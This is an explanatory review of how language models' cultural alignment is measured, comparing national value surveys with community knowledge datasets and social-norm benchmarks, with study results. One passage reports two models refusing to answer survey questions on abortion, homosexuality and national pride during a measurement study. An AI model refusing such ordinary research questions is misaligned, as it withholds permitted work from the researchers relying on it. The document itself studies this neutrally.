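# Alternatives to National Value Surveys as Cultural Targets for AI: Community Datasets and Pluralistic Alignment

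## National value surveys as a standard for AI behavior

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about religion, family, politics and morals for users all over the world. People disagree about these subjects, and a model's answers can be closer to one population's views than to another's. "Cultural alignment" is the usual name for how closely a model's answers match a population's views. To measure it, researchers compare a model's behavior with a target, which is a record of human answers or judgments. Developers can also train a model toward that target. A common target is the national average, which represents a country by the mean answer of its survey respondents. Researchers have recently proposed a range of alternatives, and how much each would gain or lose compared with national averages depends on what those averages contain.

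### From interviews to a national average

The World Values Survey started in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies, home to nearly 95 percent of the world's population. Teams of social scientists interview a national sample in each country, in rounds known as waves. Seven waves are complete, and the World Values Survey (2025) launched an eighth in January 2024, aiming to reach more than 80 countries. The questionnaire has about 250 questions, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Interviewers ask, for example, how important God is in a person's life, whether most people can be trusted, whether abortion is ever justifiable, and how proud people are of their nationality.

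Nobody can interview a whole country, so the teams draw a probability sample, one in which every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. For the seventh wave (2017–2022), the World Values Survey defined the population as adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. Selection usually runs in stages. One national team, in the World Values Survey's *WV6 Results By Country* (2019), first picked city blocks at random, then 20 households at random in each block, then one person in each household by a rule based on who had the most recent birthday. (The rule matters because otherwise interviewers end up with whoever happens to open the door.)

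Statisticians still need to correct the raw answers. If a household is selected, an adult who lives alone is certain to be interviewed, while an adult who lives with three other adults has a one in four chance, so the second person's answer gets four times the weight. Statisticians also correct for underrepresented groups. If women are 50 percent of adults but 40 percent of the sample, each woman's answer counts 1.25 times and each man's about 0.83 times. If *x* is a person's answer and *w* is that person's weight, the national average is Σ*wx* / Σ*w*.

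### Two numbers per country

Comparing countries on 250 averages is unwieldy, so much of the work on AI uses a summary devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It places each country on two scales, called the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. The first, traditional versus secular-rational values, measures how much weight people give to religion, authority and national pride. The second, survival versus self-expression values, contrasts concern for economic and physical security with tolerance, trust and individual choice.

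Both scales come from ten questions about happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, priorities for the country, and the qualities children should learn at home. Analysts standardize the answers to each question by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Then they run a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of questions along which respondents differ most. Each respondent gets a score on each of the top two combinations, and the country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

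A country's point on the map is an average of people whose values vary widely. The map's two dimensions explain more than 70 percent of the variation between countries, according to an older survey text hosted by KTH, a Swedish university. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that they explain 39 percent of the variation between individual respondents. The two analyses differ in date and data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the map captures differences between countries much better than differences between individuals.

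### Scoring a model against the map

Developers and users can change a model's answers in several ways. Prompting adds instructions to the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Preference training makes a model more likely to produce the kind of response that people picked over the alternatives.

Tao and colleagues, whose study appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, used only prompting. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, against 107 countries and territories, combining the World Values Survey with its European sister survey. The procedure, which later studies have largely copied, goes like this:

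1. Put the ten questions to the model with a plain prompt: "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." Require a bare number or option as the answer. Repeat with nine rewordings, such as "typical person" or "world citizen".
2. Code the answers as the survey codes them, standardize them with the human means and standard deviations, and apply the human component weights. The average over the ten wordings gives the model one point (*x*ₘ, *y*ₘ) on the map.
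3. Measure the straight-line distance to each country's point (*x*, *y*): *d* = √[(*xₘ* − *x*)² + (*yₘ* − *y*)²].
4. Repeat everything with a country prompt, which adds that the human being was, for example, "born in Thailand and living in Thailand". Measure the distance to Thailand again.

With the plain prompt, all five models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The country prompt, which told the model to answer as someone from a given country, cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and its distance from Jordan to 0.36. But the prompt did not help for 29 percent of countries. When GPT-4o was told to answer as a Finn, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

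Some of the remaining distance may come from the method. The trust question offers two options, so in a country where 30 percent of people say that most others can be trusted, the human average lies between them. A model that must choose one option cannot match that average.

### Findings from 2026

The Western lean also appeared outside OpenAI's models. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the procedure on five open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). They also used software to search for a better country prompt, scoring each candidate by map distance and testing the best one on countries left out of the search. The optimized column below shows the results of their most successful setup.

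| Model | Plain prompt | Country prompt | Optimized country prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Tao and colleagues) | 2.42 | 1.57 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Eren and colleagues) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 (Eren and colleagues) | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Eren and colleagues) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (Eren and colleagues) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimized prompts worked better than the handwritten one for every model here except Llama 3.3. Rewriting the instruction can halve Llama 4's distance, which is useful for steering the model but makes the distance harder to treat as a fixed property of it.

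In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) examined this point by putting the ten questions to twelve models, mostly small ones, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Changing the tone alone moved one model by 2.4 map units, though another barely shifted. For each model and question, they compared the combined variation from random sampling and wording with the spread between models. The combined variation was larger in 42 percent of cases. Two models could not be placed on the map because one would not answer the questions about abortion and homosexuality, and the other would not answer the question about national pride.

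That ratio uses the difference between models as its baseline, so a bad score means that the question cannot reliably tell one model from the rest. The broad Western lean still holds, because Finland and Jordan lie about four units apart and every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed in the self-expression half of the map under the neutral tone. Finer comparisons, such as a claim that some model is more Dutch than Swiss, are probably unreliable.

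Newer models do better when the prompt names a country. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 countries. Naming the country reduced the average distance from 0.49–0.62 to 0.15–0.24. The paper's map uses a different scale, so these distances can't be compared directly with those in the table, but the proportional drops can. They were 61 to 71 percent, against 35 percent for GPT-4o in the earlier study. Better models may explain the larger drop, but the question format may also have contributed. The paper asked models for the percentage of people who would choose each option, so a model's average could fall between options, as a country's does. Even with the country named, three of the four models still placed countries too far toward self-expression.

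Daryani and colleagues also checked which past survey wave best matched each model's answer when the prompt gave no year. On average, the best match was 4.5 to 7 years older than the country's latest survey, and naming that survey's year in the prompt made almost no difference.

### The case for keeping the survey

The strongest argument for the survey is that outsiders know how its respondents came to be in it. Each national team in the seventh wave had to document its sampling stages and the chances of selection, and most had to reach an effective sample of at least 1,000 or 1,200 people, meaning the precision of a simple random sample of that size. With 1,200 people, a percentage near 50 carries a sampling margin of roughly 3 points either way. A collection of volunteers, however large, supports no such calculation by itself. (Practice has been less tidy than the rule: the documentation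 of the World Values Survey for its fifth wave allows for some countries using quotas.)

National value surveys also make countries easier to compare. National teams work from one master questionnaire and translate it into every language that at least 15 percent of the population speaks. A difference between the results for Peru and Pakistan is therefore much more likely to reflect a difference between their people than a difference in the questions asked. The data have gaps, however, and these are not random. Tao and colleagues had to drop Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions.

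The survey also publishes individual responses for free, so researchers don't have to rely on national averages. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) turned individual respondents' answers into short written value profiles, which would have been impossible with national means alone. They had models answer other survey questions as those respondents, then averaged the results. In most combinations of model and country, this predicted the national means better than a country prompt did, with the largest gains in places such as Ghana.

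National value surveys are also repeated in waves. Daryani and colleagues could detect a lag only because interviewers had gone back to the same countries at least three times since about 1999. Repetition also shows when the target is getting old. The latest German answers in their study date from 2018, so a model that had correctly picked up a later change in German values would have lost points for it.

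### Three choices inside every target

A national average depends on which questions are chosen, who answers them, and how analysts summarize the answers. Someone can reject one of these choices and keep the other two.

National value surveys ask questions such as how justifiable abortion is, and the answers are little help in working out what a guest should bring to dinner or which of two chatbot replies a person in Lagos would find more useful. Tao and colleagues themselves warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its behavior in ordinary use. Some researchers therefore collect everyday cultural knowledge, ratings of how acceptable a behavior is, or choices between model responses. These projects often recruit volunteers or paid online workers instead of a probability sample, so they lose the survey's best feature, which is that researchers know how respondents were selected.

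How survey answers are summarized is a separate issue, because a mean can hide disagreement. In an invented example, people in two countries rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In country A, half answer 5 and half answer 6, while in country B, half answer 1 and half answer 10. Both countries have a mean of 5.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 in A and 4.5 in B.

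Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over 5 and 6. Its mean matches both countries' means exactly, even though nobody in country B answered 5 or 6. Comparing whole distributions reveals the mismatch. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) scores models on World Values Survey questions by how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the model's distribution into the country's. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the model would get 1 for country A and about 0.56 for country B, because every answer would have to move four of the nine possible steps to match B.

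The problem extends beyond invented countries. Abels and colleagues found that models' answers varied much less than people's, and they developed a correction that widens the spread without changing the mean. A score based on the mean therefore cannot reflect the improvement.

The interviews in country B already show the split, so the example doesn't require a new survey. A developer could keep the records and replace the average by having a model give 1 and 10 equally often, set out both positions when a user asks about abortion, or argue from whichever position the user names. New data alone would not stop averaging from hiding the split. If people in country B rated chatbot replies instead, and half loved a reply that the other half hated, a developer who averaged the ratings would conclude that the country found it middling.

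## Cultural knowledge collected from communities

Some researchers think a model should learn everyday customs, such as what children eat at school or whether customers tip, from members of the communities that follow them. They build bottom-up datasets from these members' posts, answers or ratings.

The best argument for collecting cultural knowledge from communities is that a lot of everyday culture is missing from the texts that models learn from. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) mentions birthday food, common spices and the sports children play at school. Everyone in a place knows these things, but few people put them on Wikipedia. In a Google project, *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2025) collected cultural items for 29 countries from Wikidata, an open database, then had a language model list up to 300 more for each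 country and topic. About 90 percent of the resulting items were landmarks and historical events. When the researchers asked people in nine of the countries about food, clothing and festivals, they still got roughly 200 new items per topic.

### Knowing a practice and holding a value

*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 378 papers on culture and language technology, distinguishes the ability to know and use facts about a culture, such as which foods a kosher diet prohibits, from the ability to behave in a way that agrees with the culture's values. A model can get every kosher rule right without taking any position on whether people should keep kosher.

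A practice can be common in a region even if many people there disapprove of it. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, told their annotators (the people they recruited to write and answer questions) to avoid stereotypical questions, such as who usually does the house chores in a region. Suppose women do most of the chores in some region, and everyone there knows this but half of them object to it. A dataset that recorded the answer "women" would be accurate, but a model that treated this answer as the region's view of how to divide housework would misrepresent the people who object. Ratings of how acceptable a behavior is come closer to values, but the datasets in this section mostly record practices.

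### Building a knowledge base from comments

Social media is the largest supply of people talking about daily life, and also the messiest. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, objected that earlier collections relied on formal sources and stated each practice flatly, as if everyone in a group did it. They wanted to gather many comments about the same practice and record how far the commenters agreed. They started with 34,000 TikTok posts and 720,000 English comments from 2019 to 2023, and processed them as follows:

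1. **Find comments about culture.** A small classifier, which they trained on 280 hand-labeled examples, sorted relevant comments from irrelevant ones. It was right on 79 percent of 100 test comments and kept about 400,000.
2. **Extract the content.** Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, turned each comment into fields such as cultural group, setting, actor, behavior, goal and topic, plus a 1 or 0 for agreement. Human checkers found it 82 percent accurate across the fields.
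3. **Flip the negatives.** An optional step turns "Japanese people do not tip, agreement 1" into "Japanese people tip, agreement 0", so that opposite comments can end up in the same group.
4. **Group similar records.** Software clustered the records by meaning and discarded clusters with fewer than five, which left about 13,000. The clusters scored 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a score near zero means that neighboring clusters overlap.
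5. **Write one entry per cluster.** Mixtral, another open-weight model, summarized each cluster. Checkers gave its summaries 89.7 percent for fidelity to the originals.
6. **Calculate agreement.** The agreement score is the average of the 1s and 0s in the cluster, to one decimal place.
7. **Moderate.** A toxicity filter removed some entries. A keyword list and a second classifier, 77 percent accurate, flagged others for people to review.

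The result was 11,754 entries about 730 cultural groups. A slightly modified pipeline produced another 11,236 from Reddit.

The error rates don't simply multiply, because four sound comments can outweigh one bad extraction. In a final check of 200 random TikTok entries, annotators rated 84.5 percent as meaningful and 93.3 percent as traceable, meaning they could find related information online. A traceable entry isn't necessarily true, but Shi and colleagues chose this standard because self-reported customs are hard to fact-check.

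I would not take every entry at face value.

One entry with a perfect agreement score describes Alabamians enjoying trips to In-N-Out and riding in the back of a truck, which may reflect one person's road trip rather than a shared culture. The TikTok comments came from posts tagged #culturaldifference or #cultureshock. People usually use these hashtags when they have noticed something odd, so habits that surprise nobody are likely to be missing, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Commenters also may not belong to the group they describe. For instance, an entry about Americans in France concerns their confusion over electricity bills and driving habits.

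The agreement score mixes practice with approval. The dataset defines it as the percentage of people who agree, but the extracting model was instructed to mark a behavior 1 if the comment treated it as a norm and 0 if it treated it as taboo. The entry saying that Australians do not usually tip has a score of 0.5, which could mean that half the commenters tip, that half approve of tipping, or that half thought the claim was wrong. The summarizing model was also instructed to keep only the dominant opinion when comments conflicted, so a minority view may be reflected only in the score.

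### What CultureBank did for models

To test models, Shi and colleagues had a language model write a realistic question for each entry, such as what gesture means "thank you" in Japan. GPT-4 then judged whether each tested model's answer contained the entry's knowledge. The columns below group the 1,169 test entries by how many comments supported each one.

| Model | Over 50 comments (70 entries) | 20 to 50 (175 entries) | 20 or fewer (924 entries) | All |
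|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| Mixtral | 73.9 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Mixtral, fine-tuned on CultureBank | 73.3 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| Mixtral, preference-trained on CultureBank | 72.4 | 70.5 | 68.1 | 68.7 |

Every model did worse on entries supported by fewer comments. Obscure customs may be harder for models to know, but entries based on a handful of comments may also be wrong more often, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Nearly four-fifths of the test entries had 20 comments or fewer.

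Training on CultureBank helped a little. The preference-trained Mixtral gained 1.8 points overall, though it lost ground on the best-supported entries. In 50 side-by-side comparisons, human judges preferred it to the original 36 percent of the time and called 49 percent a tie. (The judges found this hard, partly because they did not come from the cultures in question.)

The fine-tuned version also moved closer to human answers on a set of survey questions, from 79.5 to 81.8 on a similarity score. Learning about practices can apparently shift a model's answers about values, but the change was small and there was no survey-trained model for comparison. On a separate test with American and Indian labels, the fine-tuned version gained up to 1.6 points, while the preference-trained one lost 3.6 points on the American labels and 5.4 on the Indian ones.

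### Asking five people the same question

Myung and colleagues built BLEnD, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions for testing models), by asking people directly instead of mining their comments. Native annotators wrote questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that fitted only one country, leaving 500 templates such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They used these templates in 16 countries or regions and 13 languages.

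Five annotators usually answered each question. They had to have lived in the place for more than half their lives, except in North Korea, where few people were available. Each could give up to three short answers, and local reviewers merged different wordings of the same answer and counted the votes. On average, the most popular answer got 3.16 votes out of 5. This average excludes "I don't know" responses because the team replaced them. There was about one such response per question overall, and nearly two in Northern Nigeria.

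Asking the same questions everywhere, as the World Values Survey does with its master questionnaire, makes places comparable but tends to miss customs peculiar to one place. For example, CultureBank has an entry about Norwegian children eating candy only on Saturdays, which a template would probably not have turned up. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that questions from templates may not reflect how local knowledge naturally comes up.

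In 2024, Myung and colleagues tested 16 models on short-answer questions from BLEnD. The models averaged 79 percent on questions about the United States, 69 percent for Spain, 51 for Iran, 21 for Northern Nigeria and 12 for Ethiopia. An answer counted as correct if it matched any annotator's, so a snack that one person named counted as much as one that all five named. BLEnD records disagreement among annotators, but this score doesn't measure whether a model can recognize it.

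### Missing knowledge or weak language skills

The American questions were in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, so the gap in scores reflects both knowledge of a country and command of its language. The 2026 extension of BLEnD helps separate the two. Ousidhoum and colleagues added 17 pairings of language and place, for a total of 33, and invited teams to enter their systems. The additions include the Basque Country, Ireland and four languages of Singapore.

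The main results cover only the new pairings, because the old questions have been public since 2024 and models may have trained on them. Some systems got perfect scores on China and near-perfect scores on Ethiopia in Amharic. Because the answers may have leaked, those scores are poor evidence that models have closed the gap on Ethiopia.

On the new short-answer questions, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt averaged 59.5 percent, the same as the top-ranked team, which gave GPT-5.2 retrieved documents about each region. Multiple-choice scores were much higher, at 92.7 percent for GPT-4.1 and 94.8 percent for the best team. Models can usually pick the local answer from four options, but they often fail to produce it when no options are given. The table shows GPT-4.1's short-answer scores for six places.

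| Place and local language | Questions in local language | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6 | 67.4 |
| Japan, Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Sri Lanka, Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Morocco, Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 |

The score differs by 19 points between the two languages, even though Irish customs are the same in both. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts only exact matches after simplifying word forms. When one team had people regrade its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. Even a well-informed local would probably score below 100 percent, since a sixth person can easily give an answer that the first five didn't.

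Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of language separately, using about 80 models, 13 languages and multiple-choice questions from other sources. They modeled the chance of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᶿ), where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. They compared each model's ability in the local language with its ability in English, once on general questions and once on questions about the local culture.

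For Telugu and Nepali, using the local language instead of English lowered models' ability by 1.22 on general questions but by only 0.27 on cultural ones. The difference, 0.95, is an estimate of how much the local language helps a model access local knowledge. It was positive in 98 percent of the reported combinations of model and language. Even without adjusting for the drop on general questions, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly did better on cultural questions in the local language than in English.

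The subtraction is valid only if weak language skills lower scores equally on both kinds of question. Translation could also inflate the estimate, if a custom becomes harder to recognize under an English name. Still, a low score in a local language may mean that the model needs more training in the language rather than more facts about the place.

Knowing a custom and applying it are also different skills. For *CulturALL*, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,610 questions set in concrete situations across 51 regions, where a model has to work out which custom matters. The best of the 2025 models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, scored 44 percent. The score is low partly because they made easy questions harder where they could and dropped any that all 15 model configurations solved. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model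 would fail an ordinary user.

### How much of the data comes from communities

CulturALL also shows that a dataset can have only a loose connection to the people it describes. Fifteen volunteers did the human annotation for all 51 regions, and those responsible for English, Spanish, Japanese and Korean were Chinese nationals who had studied the languages. Lin and colleagues also collected material from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, by searching in Chinese. Chinese users' knowledge of Japan may well be correct and useful, but it isn't the same as what Japanese people say about themselves.

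Stepanyan and colleagues had people check only the 30 percent of their language model's generated items with the least web search popularity. Three native annotators reviewed each of these items, and one "yes" was enough to keep it. This low threshold helps keep customs that only some regions share, but it also lets in mistakes.

Mixtures like these are normal. Chakraborty and colleagues sorted the methods in 320 dataset papers into four kinds:

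- human-sourced data, from crowdworkers, native speakers or subject experts;
- existing material, such as social media, textbooks, exams and Wikipedia;
- data built on cultural research, including value surveys;
- synthetic data, from machine translation or language models.

Papers most often drew on native speakers and cultural experts, existing knowledge sources, web data and synthetic generation. Value surveys and social science theories were relatively rare. Most papers combined several of these sources, and even the most common combination appeared in fewer than 20 papers, so the datasets do not divide cleanly into human and synthetic. For CultureBank, for example, people wrote the comments, and language models extracted, summarized and worded the entries.

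The review also found that 72.8 percent of papers used language as their main stand-in for culture, while 22.2 percent used a country or region. A dataset that defines culture by language could group Spain and Mexico together as "Spanish", whereas BLEnD treats them separately.

### What five answers can establish

Suppose that three of five annotators name the same breakfast. If the five were a random sample, how common could that breakfast be in the whole population? With *p* = 0.6, *n* = 5 and *z* = 1.96, a standard formula for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives the 95 percent range:

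[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The result is roughly 23 to 88 percent, so the breakfast could be the habit of a minority or of a large majority. A national sample of 1,200 would narrow that to about 3 points either way. Even if all five answers matched, the lower end would be only 57 percent. These ranges also assume a random sample, which annotators rarely are.

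Five people are still enough to identify customs that almost everyone follows, but too few to describe well the customs that divide people. If 95 percent of a population shares a habit, at least three of five randomly chosen people will share it more than 99 percent of the time. If 60 percent share it, the chance falls to 68 percent. Averaging a benchmark score over 500 questions also reduces some of the noise, but less so if the same five people answer every question, because any bias they share affects all 500.

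Unlike a value survey, these datasets cover everyday facts about things like snacks and school sports. They can also describe regions within a country, such as Assam and West Java, and distinguish between places that share a language. In 2024, for example, GPT-4 scored about 32 points higher on questions about South Korea than on questions about North Korea. BLEnD's vote counts at least show where five people disagreed, which a single "correct" answer would hide.

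Community datasets are a weak substitute for a survey on abortion, religion or the division of housework, where a developer needs to know what people approve of and how many of them do. More annotators would help estimate how many. Estimating a 60 percent answer to within about 10 points either way takes roughly 92 randomly chosen people. Doing this for every question and place in BLEnD would take 736,000 responses instead of about 40,000. It would be cheaper to keep five people for most questions and recruit larger samples only where the five disagree, although five people will sometimes agree by chance on a question that divides the country.

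## Social norm datasets as targets for behavior

A social norm is a shared judgment of how acceptable a behavior is in a given situation, such as laughing out loud in a library. Social norm datasets record approval, as value surveys do, but they cover everyday situations, as BLEnD does. Researchers who prefer these datasets as targets argue that a model needs judgments about particular acts, because people who hold the same value can expect opposite behavior.

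*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) includes an example set in Egypt, in which Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's house to show how much he enjoyed the meal. He wants to express appreciation of the host's effort, which is the value behind the relevant norm. But the rule is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance, so Rao and colleagues label his behavior unacceptable. A model that had learned only how much Egyptians value hospitality would probably get this wrong.

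Giving models concrete norms seems to help. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) used one model to write norms and passed them to eleven others, which answered 2,315 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose for ten of them. The models were already doing well, so the gains could not be large. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, went from 94.0 to 97.7 percent.

### Common behavior and approved behavior

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people usually do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve of. Developers need data on descriptive norms if a model is to describe a place accurately, and data on injunctive norms if it is to avoid giving offense. CultureBank's agreement score does not distinguish between the two.

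In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked people around the world how appropriate and how common 150 combinations of behavior and situation were. The worldwide averages of the two ratings correlated at .84, so perceived commonness accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in approval. Norms presumably influence what people do, and people may also infer that common behavior is acceptable.

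A dataset of practices therefore gives a decent first guess at what people approve of. The guess is least accurate where people disapprove of common practices around them, as with the division of housework. A worldwide correlation can't show how often that happens within a country.

### From an etiquette guide to 2,633 stories

NormAd-ETI, the dataset with Michael's dinner, covers etiquette in 75 countries. Rao and colleagues built it as follows:

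1. **Collect norms.** They took etiquette norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, and grouped them into basic etiquette, eating, visiting and gifts.
2. **Write stories.** For each country and subcategory, GPT-4 Turbo wrote nine short stories that name no country: three that follow a norm ("yes"), three that break one ("no") and three "neutral" ones. It also wrote a rule of thumb and an abstract value for each story. For neutral stories, the norm came from a different cultural region, so that the rule would have no bearing on the story.
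3. **Filter.** GPT-4 checked the stories against their rules in three rounds, and the team regenerated those that failed. Two more checks removed 93 items and left 2,633.
4. **Validate.** Paid online workers checked a sample of 300.

A model reads a story and judges whether the character's behavior is acceptable, given one of three levels of context: the rule ("avoid eating with your left hand"), the value plus the country ("hygiene in dining", India), or the country alone. If given the rule, the model only has to compare two pieces of text, but with just the country it must supply the norm itself.

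The table compares the 2024 scores with newer ones from *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), which used a corrected release of 2,615 items. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | Rule | Value and country | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2024 model (Rao and colleagues) | 87.6 | 63 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Singh and colleagues) | 89.5 | 62.6 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Singh and colleagues) | 92.8 | 71.5 | 65.3 |
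| People (Rao and colleagues) | 95.6 | 91.6 | – |

The human scores come from very few people. Two Indian graduate students judged 480 stories with the rule. For the value and country, three students each from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories about their own country.

GPT-5.6 Luna looks no better than the models of 2024 when it isn't shown the rule, but the neutral label distorts the comparison. A story is labeled "neutral" when the rule is irrelevant to it, and at the country level the model doesn't see the rule. In one item, Maria greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The model's only context is the word "Peru", and the hidden rule is about dressing neatly. The correct answer is therefore "neutral", although most people would say that Maria behaved well.

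A model that got every "yes" and "no" item right and every neutral item wrong would score 69.5 percent (1,818 of 2,615). Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to that when given only the country, recognizing 96 percent of acceptable acts and 91 percent of violations but getting none of the neutral items right. GPT-5.6 Luna had a more serious weakness, because it recognized only 62 percent of violations. When Singh and colleagues made models choose between "yes" and "no", Luna accepted 19 of 22 breaches of Latin American gift etiquette, while Gemini accepted one.

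The low scores with value and country are harder to excuse, since the students did well on neutral items in that condition. The prompt's wording explains part of the gap. The original prompt offers "neither" as an answer without defining it. Adding a one-clause definition raised the seven tested models' average on neutral items from 14 to 50 percent, but lowered their average on the other items by 13 points.

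Results also vary between studies. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 59 percent of the "yes" and "no" items right when it wasn't given a country and 54 percent when it was. In Singh and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna got about 80 percent of such items right when given only the country. The newer model probably doesn't explain all of that difference.

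### How much of NormAd-ETI comes from communities

The Cultural Atlas exists to teach Australians about other cultures. Its makers interview members of communities around the world, and community experts, religious leaders and academics review the text. Community members contribute, but editors write the text for outsiders. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Atlas captures only the dominant account of each country and leaves out differences between regions and social classes.

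Validators in the United States, Mexico and India judged, among other things, whether each rule followed from the Atlas and whether the label fitted the story and the rule. They endorsed 84 percent of what they checked. This is good evidence that GPT-4 followed its source, but because nobody asked Egyptians, it is little evidence of whether they would mind Michael's empty plate.

Descriptions of norms drafted by a model can change substantially when people from the culture check them. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.0 Pro describe the norms in clips from American and Chinese television shows, then had annotators from each culture correct the descriptions. The annotators changed 18 to 26 percent of the fields for the American shows and 42 to 53 percent for the Chinese ones. All three annotators agreed on 54 percent of the American items but only 14 percent of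 the Chinese ones. GPT-4 had the Atlas to work from, so it may have made fewer mistakes than Gemini, but its mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across 75 countries.

Each story also has a single correct label, without even BLEnD's vote counts to suggest how many people accept the rule.

A norm dataset can itself be derived from the value survey it might replace. For *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) had a language model use South Korean answers to the World Values Survey to write concrete norms for Korean conversation. Native speakers or cultural experts then checked the norms.

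### Asking people in 90 societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms (Eriksson et al., 2025) surveyed 25,422 participants in 90 societies about 15 behaviors, such as kissing, arguing, eating and reading a newspaper, in ten situations, such as a funeral, a job interview and a bus. To avoid tiring participants, the researchers gave each one a random subset of the combinations to rate on a six-point scale, coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The average for one combination in one society is typically based on 54 ratings.

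The method produces degrees of approval that researchers can compare across societies, which NormAd-ETI's labels can't provide. It also fixes the list of behaviors in advance, so nobody had the chance to mention leaving food on a plate. (The survey left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait.)

Societies largely agreed on which acts are more acceptable than others, and the differences between them were fairly small. Values predicted some of these differences. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, but relatively strict about inconsiderate behavior in particular situations.

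Norms also change. The researchers compared their results with a survey from about twenty years earlier and found that crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies in the comparison, while flirting had become less acceptable in most. A model trained toward a norm dataset would need updates, as would one trained toward a value survey.

### Testing models on everyday norms

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked models to estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give each scenario. They wrote down two predictions based on GPT-5's results, then confirmed both on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

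They measured two kinds of error. To compare the size of the differences between societies, they divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages for each scenario. A result of 1 means the model's estimates vary as much as the survey averages. They also calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, which shows whether the model distinguishes stricter societies from more permissive ones.

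| Model | Share of real variation | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 |

The last column shows how well each model ordered the 150 scenarios within one society. Those correlations are high, but they are weak evidence of local knowledge, because societies agree so much that a model could do well by giving the worldwide average for every country. The correlations across societies, which do test local knowledge, are low.

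Models did better on the value map. Daryani and colleagues found that naming a country moved models much closer to that country's position. The results don't conflict, since the measures and model versions differ, but a model can apparently come close to a country's values and still do poorly on its manners.

Kissing and flirting were exceptions, with GPT-5's correlation across societies averaging .62 and .58, compared with .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. Models did better on behaviors that respondents considered vulgar, even after the researchers adjusted for how much societies differed. This may be because people write more about cultural differences in kissing than about where it is rude to read a newspaper, but the explanation is tentative because the data cover only 15 behaviors.

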